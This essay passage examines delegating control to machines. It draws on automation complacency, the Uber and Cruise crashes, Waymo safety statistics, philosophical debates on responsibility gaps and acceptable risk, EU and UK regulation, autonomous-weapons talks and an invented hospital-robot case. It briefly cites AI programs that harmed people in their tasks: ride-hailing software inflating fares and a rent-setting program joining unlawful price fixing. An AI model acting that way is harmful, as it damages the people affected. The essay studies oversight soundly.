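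This became known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* connects it with the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where operators had trouble working out what was happening and regaining control. But *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, which reviews how machines turn operators into supervisors, points out that automation has also made flying safer. The accidents are cases where the automation stopped helping, and looking only at them leaves out the flights where it prevented a mistake.

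In a more recent example from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, it was while they still carried out every examination themselves, with full conscious control of the instrument.

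Some made-up numbers show how a better machine can produce a worse result. Suppose a machine makes a dangerous mistake on a fraction $f$ of trips, and its supervisor misses a fraction $m$ of those mistakes. The chance of an uncorrected mistake on a trip is then

$$P = fm$$

With a machine that errs once in 100 trips, the supervisor stays alert and misses one mistake in ten, so $P$ is 1 in 1,000. The makers then improve the machine until it errs once in 500 trips. The supervisor gets bored and misses eight mistakes in ten, so $P$ rises to 1.6 in 1,000. If the machine erred only once in 10,000 trips, it would be much safer than either arrangement even without a supervisor.

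The danger is therefore greatest when a machine works well enough that its supervisor gets bored but still needs supervision. Engineers can deal with this by giving the supervisor more to do or by improving the machine until it can run safely on its own.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel sat a safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

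The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. It had also programmed that system to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and turned the wheel only in the last instant. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

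The safety driver nominally had nearly all the control of an ordinary driver, since she could see the road and had a wheel and a brake. But she had very little control in practice, because she would have had to notice the danger first. The supervisor of the third van in the earlier comparison could halt it in time only because he or she was alert. Uber had previously put two people in each test car but had cut this to one, so nobody was there to notice if she looked away.

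Her inattention was a serious failure, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had relied on her to make up for software that couldn't handle a common situation, and psychologists had known for decades that this kind of job was difficult. In 2014, *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, had already advised designers to be especially careful about the balance between person and machine when a human supervisor will be held responsible for failures.

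The crash is good evidence against combining an unreliable machine with a supervisor who does little supervising. We can't infer much from it about delegating to a machine that works, or about a car designed to drive without anyone at the wheel.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In a peer-reviewed paper that divides crashes into eleven types, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to the summary in Jang (2026), *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Waymo produced the research itself, so an outside check is useful.

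*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes involving driverless Waymo cars with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, and their paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Companies with self-driving cars must report even very minor collisions to the federal government, while people often don't report a scraped bumper. So Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024.

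The table gives crashes per million miles. A ratio of 0.32 means Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate. If the 95 per cent confidence interval includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Vehicle hits the one in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
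| Another vehicle hits it from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

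The overall reduction and the reduction in injuries are both far too large to be luck. The pedestrian figure rests on one crash and the cyclist figure on three, so they show very little either way. Waymo has published figures for a much longer distance, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65.

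Two studies offer evidence against the idea that driverless cars avoid hitting other vehicles by braking so suddenly that other vehicles hit them. Jang looked at rear-end crashes above a certain severity involving driverless cars from all companies. The driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. Sudden braking could produce this pattern, but Jang found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact. In Teoh and colleagues' figures, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit cars driven by people, and perhaps less often.

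No person was steering these cars. A reduction of this size would be hard to explain if giving up direct conscious control generally made driving more dangerous. Some crashes still happen. In 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### What the crash figures leave out

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in Teoh and colleagues' 50 million miles, which sounds impressive. But human drivers in the same places had 4,895 fatal involvements in about 222 billion miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would bring only about 1.1 on average, and the chance of having none would be

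$$e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$$

So a car no better than a human driver would have had a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. Waymo's later figures, which combine deaths with serious injuries, show about 3 such crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate, or 95 per cent fewer. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it doesn't give a separate rate for deaths.

The roads also differ. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the period Teoh and colleagues studied. Almost half of the Waymo crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. The reduction also varied by city, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3 per cent higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo adjusts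 its own comparison for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but none of those cities gets much snow.

Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are missing from police records. This gives human drivers a rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo's rate is lower in both cases, but the size of the reduction depends on the estimate of unreported crashes.

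A tow is a poor sign of a serious crash, because companies send for a truck whenever a self-driving car can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the self-driving car needed towing, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants to injure. In Jang's data, 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of similar human ones. Counting only occupied cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but part of the reduction comes from cars being empty rather than from better driving.

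The human drivers in these comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, as IIHS president David Harkey pointed out in the institute's announcement of the results, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing machines with drivers as they are makes sense for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, but it doesn't show how the machines compare with a careful driver who is watching the road. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way.

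Human drivers often have older cars, too. An insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles allowed for this by also comparing Waymo's cars with the newest human-driven vehicles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than the newest ones, so the age of the cars apparently makes little difference.

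Remote assistance is the most important limit on what the crash figures show about giving up control. Waymo's staff can help its cars from a distance, as Teoh and colleagues note, and the figures don't show how the cars would do without that help. The company can also change the software or take the cars off the road, whereas nobody can reach the van once it has set off. The taxis are therefore evidence that a car can be safe without anyone consciously steering it, but they don't show that it would be safe if nobody could help or stop it.

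### Driverless cars that did worse

Driverless cars in the same city have had different crash rates, so the absence of a driver doesn't determine how dangerous a car is. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per mile in San Francisco and found a higher rate for driverless cars run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, than for Waymo's. The samples were small, with about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

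In that study, self-driving cars with a safety driver on board had about the same crash rate as human drivers. We can't conclude that safety drivers make no difference, because companies use them mainly while their software is still in development. A proper test would run the same software on the same streets with and without a safety driver, but companies have reason not to remove the safety driver when they don't yet trust the software.

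One crash suggests that a person on board would have helped. In October 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her. A driver who had seen her fall in front of the car would almost certainly have stopped and not moved again. Cruise's software did not recognise what had happened. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and the one in Tempe as the two that damaged public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes.

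Having no driver was a disadvantage in that case, because she would have had information the machine lacked. But a different driver might have panicked and pulled away, and a better program would have kept the car still. As with the wolves and the snow, the problem was that the machine responded to the wrong features of its situation.

Driving is also a narrower task than much of what people now delegate. A taxi has one destination, and traffic law already covers much of how to reach it. A program told to raise profits can go wrong in far more ways. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing software with this goal that urged drivers to move elsewhere to push up fares artificially, and a rent-setting program that took part in unlawful price fixing. A good driving record is little evidence that programs like these are safe, so they need testing at their own tasks. Even for driving, the figures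 cover only a past period in which no fault happened to spread through a whole fleet at once.

### Doing more because it is easier

Delegation may increase harm because people do more of a task when it gets easier, and this can happen even with good machines, clear instructions and alert supervisors. Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating could become more common even if machines made nobody more willing to cheat, because people would delegate more often and each instruction has some chance of being dishonest. Teoh and colleagues similarly warn that robotaxis could lose some or all of their benefit if they put more traffic on the roads.

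The size of the increase matters. If people travel $m$ miles and have $r$ crashes per mile, the number of crashes is

$$C = mr$$

Suppose that driverless taxis replace human drivers in a town and have 0.32 times their crash rate. The total number of crashes falls unless people travel more than about 3.1 times as far as before ($1/0.32$). That much extra traffic seems unlikely, though traffic could well grow enough to cancel part of the gain. The calculation is less favourable for cheating. If people are no more honest when they delegate, and the machine refuses less often than a person would, every additional instruction adds to the total amount of cheating.

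More delegation isn't inevitable. In both of the experiments where people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one on die rolls and one on taxes, Köbis and colleagues found that 74 per cent of participants would rather do the task themselves in future. They suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, or making it the default. The effect of greater use also doesn't depend on who is in control. If a town halved the price of ordinary taxis, people would take more of them and there would be more crashes, even though every taxi had a conscious driver.

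## How robots and automated systems should be assessed

Anyone who approves a machine, such as a road authority or a hospital manager, must decide what to check. If lack of control were a risk in itself, it would count against any machine that nobody steers, and the obvious remedy would be to put a person back at the controls. If lack of control matters only for other reasons, an assessor should examine those reasons directly, and a person at the controls may not help with them.

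### Whom to blame

Many philosophers start with the question of blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap. He argued that people who make or use a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for all of it. He thought people couldn't manage without such machines, so he didn't conclude that they should give them up.

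Robert Sparrow, who also doubts that machines can be moral, drew a harsher conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose one bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it would choose some targets itself, the officer who launched it didn't choose this one, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that an army can't fight justly unless somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes, so armies shouldn't use such weapons. If he is right, even very accurate autonomous weapons have a serious fault.

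Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. On their definition, there is a gap exactly when blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Assuming that the machine isn't a moral agent and so can't take the blame itself, their argument is that the following four claims are inconsistent:

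- (a) Blame is fitting for something the machine did.
- (b) It is impossible to blame anyone for it.
- (c) If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
- (d) If there is a reason to blame someone, it is possible to do so.

Claims (c) and (d) imply that blame is possible whenever it is fitting, so (a) and (b) can't both be true. Since a responsibility gap requires both, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the notion incoherent.

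Claim (d) applies the general principle that people have reason to do only what they can do. The principle is attractive because without it people would seem to have a reason to travel back in time and prevent the First World War. But the meaning of "can" is less clear when the act is blaming someone. Suppose a man poisons a village well and dies before anybody learns who he was. The villagers will never be able to say whom they blame, yet he deserved blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would treat the villagers' ignorance as a practical obstacle, not as a responsibility gap. So (d) must require only that there is a culprit, not that people can identify him. On that reading, (c) and (d) together amount to saying that blame is fitting only if somebody deserves it, and anyone who believes in responsibility gaps already denies that.

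Their conclusion may still be right. Blame is always blame of somebody, and when an avalanche kills a skier, we don't usually say that blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. People can certainly want somebody to blame when nobody deserves it. This is coherent and may be very painful for a victim's family, but it isn't a responsibility gap as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define one. They accept that other definitions may be useful.

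They also explain why people see gaps where there are none. One reason is that people move too quickly from "something terrible happened" to "somebody is to blame", although a person may have a justification or an excuse. Another is that people forget indirect blame, such as the blame the diabetic driver bore for setting out. A saboteur who cuts someone else's brake cables is to blame for a crash that happens miles away. Similarly, if a self-driving car hits someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are indirectly to blame. The crash in Tempe fits this pattern, since Uber's managers had chosen to rely on a lone safety driver.

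A third reason is that people compare machines with adults. Sparrow observes that a soldier who did what the weapon did would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a small child is a better comparison, because a child isn't yet a full moral agent either. Their comparison also shows where to look for blame, since many people would blame the adult who left a loaded gun on the table rather than the toddler who fired it.

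Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this also answers the worry that companies will use machines to escape blame, because anyone who sets up a machine for that purpose is indirectly to blame for what it does. They are right that such people deserve blame, but agency laundering works by stopping others from finding out who is responsible, so a manager who deserves blame may never get any. So an assessor has good reason to insist on records, and on a named person who will answer for the machine, before anyone starts using it.

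### The drunk driver and the sober driver

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem with some machines is that they have too little control. They say an agent has moral control if it can recognise moral reasons and act on them, which is close to Fischer and Ravizza's condition for responsibility. A machine that can't do this may still be able to emulate it, for example by braking for a child as a considerate driver would. An agent has a control gap exactly when its actual causal control is less than the moral control it should have or emulate.

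This definition doesn't specify how much control an agent should have. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks address this by comparing two drivers who have accidents. One is drunk and can't react properly to what is in front of him, so he exposes other people to a risk that nobody should have to accept. The other is sober and was neither negligent nor reckless. Perhaps the sun was in her eyes. They conclude that she isn't to blame and that the risk she posed was acceptable, however tragic the result. More generally, they hold that an agent has a control gap if and only if it poses morally unacceptable risks to others.

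The acceptable level can differ between kinds of agent. People may forgive a driver for getting tired, since everyone does, but be less forgiving of a machine with a flaw its makers could have removed. So a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people isn't automatically good enough. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make this point in reply to critics who thought their account implied otherwise.

On this account, a missing human operator isn't a fault in itself. The driverless airport shuttle on its fenced lane may have no control gap, while the drunk driver has one even with his hands on the wheel. A control gap can also exist before anything goes wrong, since the driver has one even if he gets home without hitting anybody.

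Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps. For a machine, this duty falls on the people they call its enablers, including its designers, its manufacturers and the officials who regulate it. It is a duty to make sure that the machine is in a position to meet other obligations, such as not running people over. They describe four ways to fulfil it:

- Make the machine a moral agent, so that it can respond to moral reasons by itself.
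- Give its operators meaningful human control, so that they understand the machine and can correct it when it goes wrong.
- Build in safety barriers. Some barriers prevent accidents, such as sensors at the entrance to a building site that detect whether people are wearing helmets. Others limit the damage, such as a backup generator.
- Change the conditions in which the machine works, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas.

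Nobody yet knows how to do the first. The second keeps people involved, but the other two can work without supervision because they lower the risk, so the machine needs less control.

### Whether control still matters separately

Since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that a control gap exists exactly when the risk is unacceptable, control may seem to have dropped out. If $r$ is the risk that an agent poses to others and $t$ is the highest level that is acceptable for that kind of agent, the agent has a control gap exactly when

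$$r > t$$

"Control gap" would then be just another name for too much risk.

The two ways of defining a control gap can also conflict. A skilled assassin knows that murder is wrong and could put his rifle down. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks treat moral control as an ability, so he has it even though he doesn't use it. But the risk he poses is clearly unacceptable, so he has a control gap under the second definition. The natural fix is to say that an agent has a control gap when it poses an unacceptable risk *because* it can't respond well enough to moral reasons, or imitate doing so. Control would then help explain the risk and identify the remedy, which is arrest for the assassin and better training or a fence for a badly trained machine.

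The sober driver example also has a problem. Suppose a garage has fitted her brakes carelessly and she has no way of knowing. She isn't to blame when they fail, but nobody should have accepted the risk of her driving that car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would point out that the mechanic may be indirectly to blame, but they can't infer from the driver's blamelessness that the risk was acceptable. An assessor therefore has to measure the risk separately, without waiting to see whether anyone deserves blame.

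Control can affect both sides of the inequality. A driver who brakes in time lowers $r$. A town's control over its vans may raise $t$, since residents could reasonably accept slightly more danger from vans they voted for and can withdraw than from vans a firm forced on them. Equally safe machines could therefore differ in whether it is acceptable to use them, so a good part of the Chandler residents' complaint still stands. Premise 3 still fails, because the vans without a vote are no more dangerous, and the firm just has less right to impose that much danger on people.

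### One car and 100,000 cars

Acceptable risk is harder to define when one program makes choices that many different people used to make. A human driver decides how cautious to be, but a self-driving car's program could follow its owner's attitude to risk or its designer's. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whose proxy the machine should be the "moral proxy problem".

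One of her examples involves a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. It is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside, and another car with two people in it is coming up from behind on the right. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that the person will trip into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. The expected numbers of deaths are

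$$0.003 \times 1 = 0.003 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.001 \times 2 = 0.002$$

A risk-neutral car would change lanes, because doing so minimises expected deaths. Thoma thinks that even after careful thought, many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

Not everyone will agree, since staying in lane makes it three times as likely that somebody dies. Her other example is more persuasive. A rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second accident saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but it is hard to criticise someone who goes where she is sure to save a life.

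These judgements change when someone has to make many such choices at once, as a designer does. The table shows the results if the machine does the same thing every time and the outcomes are independent.

| Choice | Made once | Made many times |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the first accident | Certain to save one | 100 saved in 100 choices |
| Go to the second accident | 50% chance of saving three | About 150 saved in 100 choices |
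| Stay in lane | 0.3% chance of killing one | About 300 killed in 100,000 choices |
| Change lanes | 0.1% chance of killing two | About 200 killed in 100,000 choices |

Over 100 choices, always going to the second accident has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of saving fewer people than always going to the first. To the designer, insisting on the safe option looks like a way of making sure that more people die. Thoma concludes that a machine acting for one user may properly be cautious, while a designer responsible for thousands of uses has reason to make it risk-neutral.

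She thinks both answers have drawbacks. If cars follow their designers' view, owners may have to live with choices they would never have made, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for those choices. Firms or governments would also control decisions that individuals used to make, which could lead to domination. If cars follow their owners' view, perhaps through a personal risk setting, society respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but more people will almost certainly die.

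Owners have a weaker claim in the lane example than Thoma's discussion suggests, because the car's passenger is safe either way and all the danger falls on other people. Someone who doesn't know whether she will be the person at the roadside or a passenger in the other car would presumably prefer the policy that kills 200 people to the one that kills 300. An owner's caution seems to deserve more respect when the risk is mainly to herself.

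The case for risk neutrality also depends on outcomes being independent, which may not be true of machines that share software. Suppose every car underestimates how fast other cars approach from behind. Changing lanes leads to more expected deaths than staying in lane once the chance of a crash exceeds 0.15 per cent. If the designer estimated that chance at 0.1 per cent, even a moderate underestimate would mean she had chosen the more dangerous policy for every car. A designer who is unsure of her figures therefore has good reason to be cautious, even with a large number of cars, because an error they all share doesn't average out.

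In Thoma's examples, people still have some control, because the designer decides in advance how the car will behave, with far more time to think than a driver has. Automation changes who makes the decision and how many people it affects, so an assessor needs to know whose attitude to risk a machine follows and whether the people exposed have any say in it.

### Judging the driving or requiring a person

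The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assesses self-driving vehicles mostly on their performance. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The absence of direct human control is therefore part of the definition of what the Act allows. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally not criminally liable for how the car drove itself.

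This approach assumes that what matters about a driverless car is how likely it is to cause harm and who will answer for it. The standard of a careful and competent driver is stricter than the one in most crash studies, which compare driverless cars with human drivers of every kind. If careful and competent drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, a car that crashed 60 per cent as often as the average would still fail. Regulators can't check precisely whether a car meets the standard without a crash rate for careful drivers.

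The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on human oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as programs that select job applicants, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when she is relying on it too much, disregard its output, and stop it safely. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

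Article 14 treats control as a means of reducing risk, so it differs from premise 3 despite the resemblance. Its stated purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight should match those risks. The Act also has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. Article 14's main weakness is that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer notices mistakes, and experiments on supervision give plenty of reason to doubt that she will. Regulators could deal with this by testing the person and the machine together, for instance by planting errors and counting how many she catches.

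In the talks on autonomous weapons, some participants come closer to treating a lack of human control as wrong in itself. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once someone has activated such a weapon, it can select and attack a target without further approval, so its operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Countries discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers.

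On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch, said the text requires human judgement and control to ensure that the weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But countries disagree about what control involves. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chairman asked whether people could exercise it indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey later said that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, while Austria says that humans must always remain in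 control.

A country that accepts indirect control should care a great deal about predictability, because a commander who can't tell what a weapon will do can't control it by choosing when to launch it. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross supported draft requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC (2026) linked these requirements to a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text kept human control and judgement but dropped all four requirements. Dropping them seems a mistake, since human control means little when the person can't predict what the weapon will do.

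At their November meeting, the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any country can block one. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts can still recommend that the new instrument be binding.

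The participants disagree partly because they have different views of what is wrong with these weapons. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues from outcomes, saying that the weapons could reduce the harm war does. The Red Cross wants to ban both unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. The first ban makes sense to anyone who wants to prevent harm, but the second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. It therefore fits better with the moral reading, and with the Red Cross's statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions.

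Some countries also want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, according to in den Bosch, who spoke to ThePrint in March. Existing law places its duties on states and individuals, not machines. If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right, the people who choose and launch a weapon can be indirectly to blame for what it does, and new rules would help mainly by making those people easier to identify.

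Requiring human control is more reasonable for weapons than for cars, even if only outcomes matter. Driverless cars cover millions of similar miles, so regulators can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Nobody can test a weapon that way, and an enemy will try to find the situations it handles badly. When there is no good record to judge a weapon by, having a person who understands it and can call it off is a sensible precaution, though a much weaker one if the attack is over before that person can react.

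### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital is testing 20 robots that carry linen, meals and medicines to the wards, a job porters have always done with trolleys. Together the robots make 1,000 trips a day. All these figures are invented. The porters injure someone about once in 100,000 trips, usually by bruising an ankle but occasionally by knocking over a frail patient. So far the robots have made 100,000 trips on ordinary wards and injured nobody.

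The manager first has to decide how much to rely on that record. Like Waymo's early record on deaths, it is too short to prove much, since robots exactly as dangerous as the porters would have about a 37 per cent chance ($e^{-1}$) of injuring nobody in 100,000 trips. Over 300,000 trips, which would take 300 days at 1,000 trips a day, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent ($e^{-3}$). If there were still no injuries by then, the manager could be fairly confident that the robots were safer than the porters. For now, the data are compatible with a rate three times the porters', which would mean about 11 injuries a year instead of three or four.

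She also has to consider how many people one fault could hurt. A porter who misreads a label takes one medicine to the wrong place, but the robots share a map, so a bad update to it could misdirect a whole morning's medicines. Nurses check each patient's wristband before giving a drug, but if 200 medicines were misdirected and the nurses missed one mistake in 100, about two patients would get the wrong drug. The hospital can reduce this danger by updating two robots first and waiting a week before updating the rest.

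Each robot has a red stop button, and the control room can halt the whole fleet. If a robot moves at one metre per second and a nurse needs three seconds to reach the button, the robot will travel three metres before she can stop it. She can keep it from blocking a corridor for an hour, but she can't protect a patient who steps out in front of it, so the robot's own sensors and padded bumper have to do that. Paying someone to watch 20 screens all day would probably add little. It would be better to test the arrangements by asking staff, without warning, to stop a robot and move it out of the way. The makers should also ensure that a robot never stops across a fire door.

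Someone must be responsible for a hospital's robots. That person should know, for example, that the robots' sensors sometimes miss the thin pole of a drip stand, and should have the authority to take the robots off a ward the same day. The hospital should also keep a record of each trip, so that a patient who gets hurt can find out what happened and doesn't have to prove whose fault it was.

Patients can't easily consent to meeting a robot in the corridor, but asking everyone to sign a form would be excessive, since they didn't consent to the porters' trolleys either. The hospital can put up notices, keep robots out of a patient's room if she asks, and give a patients' committee the power to suspend the service. Patients with dementia may be unable to agree or complain, and may also move in ways that the robots' makers didn't expect. The manager should accept less risk on their behalf, and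 she can learn little from the trial on ordinary wards about how the robots would behave around them.

The manager must also decide whose attitude to risk the robots should follow. A surgeon waiting for blood wants the robot to squeeze past a slow patient, while the patient would rather it waited. If each department could choose its own setting, people in a hurry would be choosing risks for others. The manager can see all 365,000 trips a year, so she is better placed to set one rule, and the patients' committee should have a say in it. She might have the robots always wait for patients, and have a porter carry anything urgent.

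The manufacturer might offer to have people in another building steer the robots by remote control. If the injury rate stayed the same, the manager would have little reason to change her assessment. She would still need a longer record, someone accountable for the service, and a way for patients to object. Remote drivers might be better at noticing that a patient was confused, but that should show up in the injury figures. They would also be less likely than robots sharing a program to all make the same mistake at once, which is a real advantage, though staged updates provide some of the same protection.

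On these figures, the manager could reasonably let the robots keep carrying linen and meals on ordinary wards, at a lower speed, while she collects more evidence. She should add medicines only once staged updates are working, and continue using porters on the dementia ward for now. If a robot injures somebody, she should stop all 20 until an engineer has found out whether they share the fault, although she would not need to stop all the porters if one of them injured somebody.
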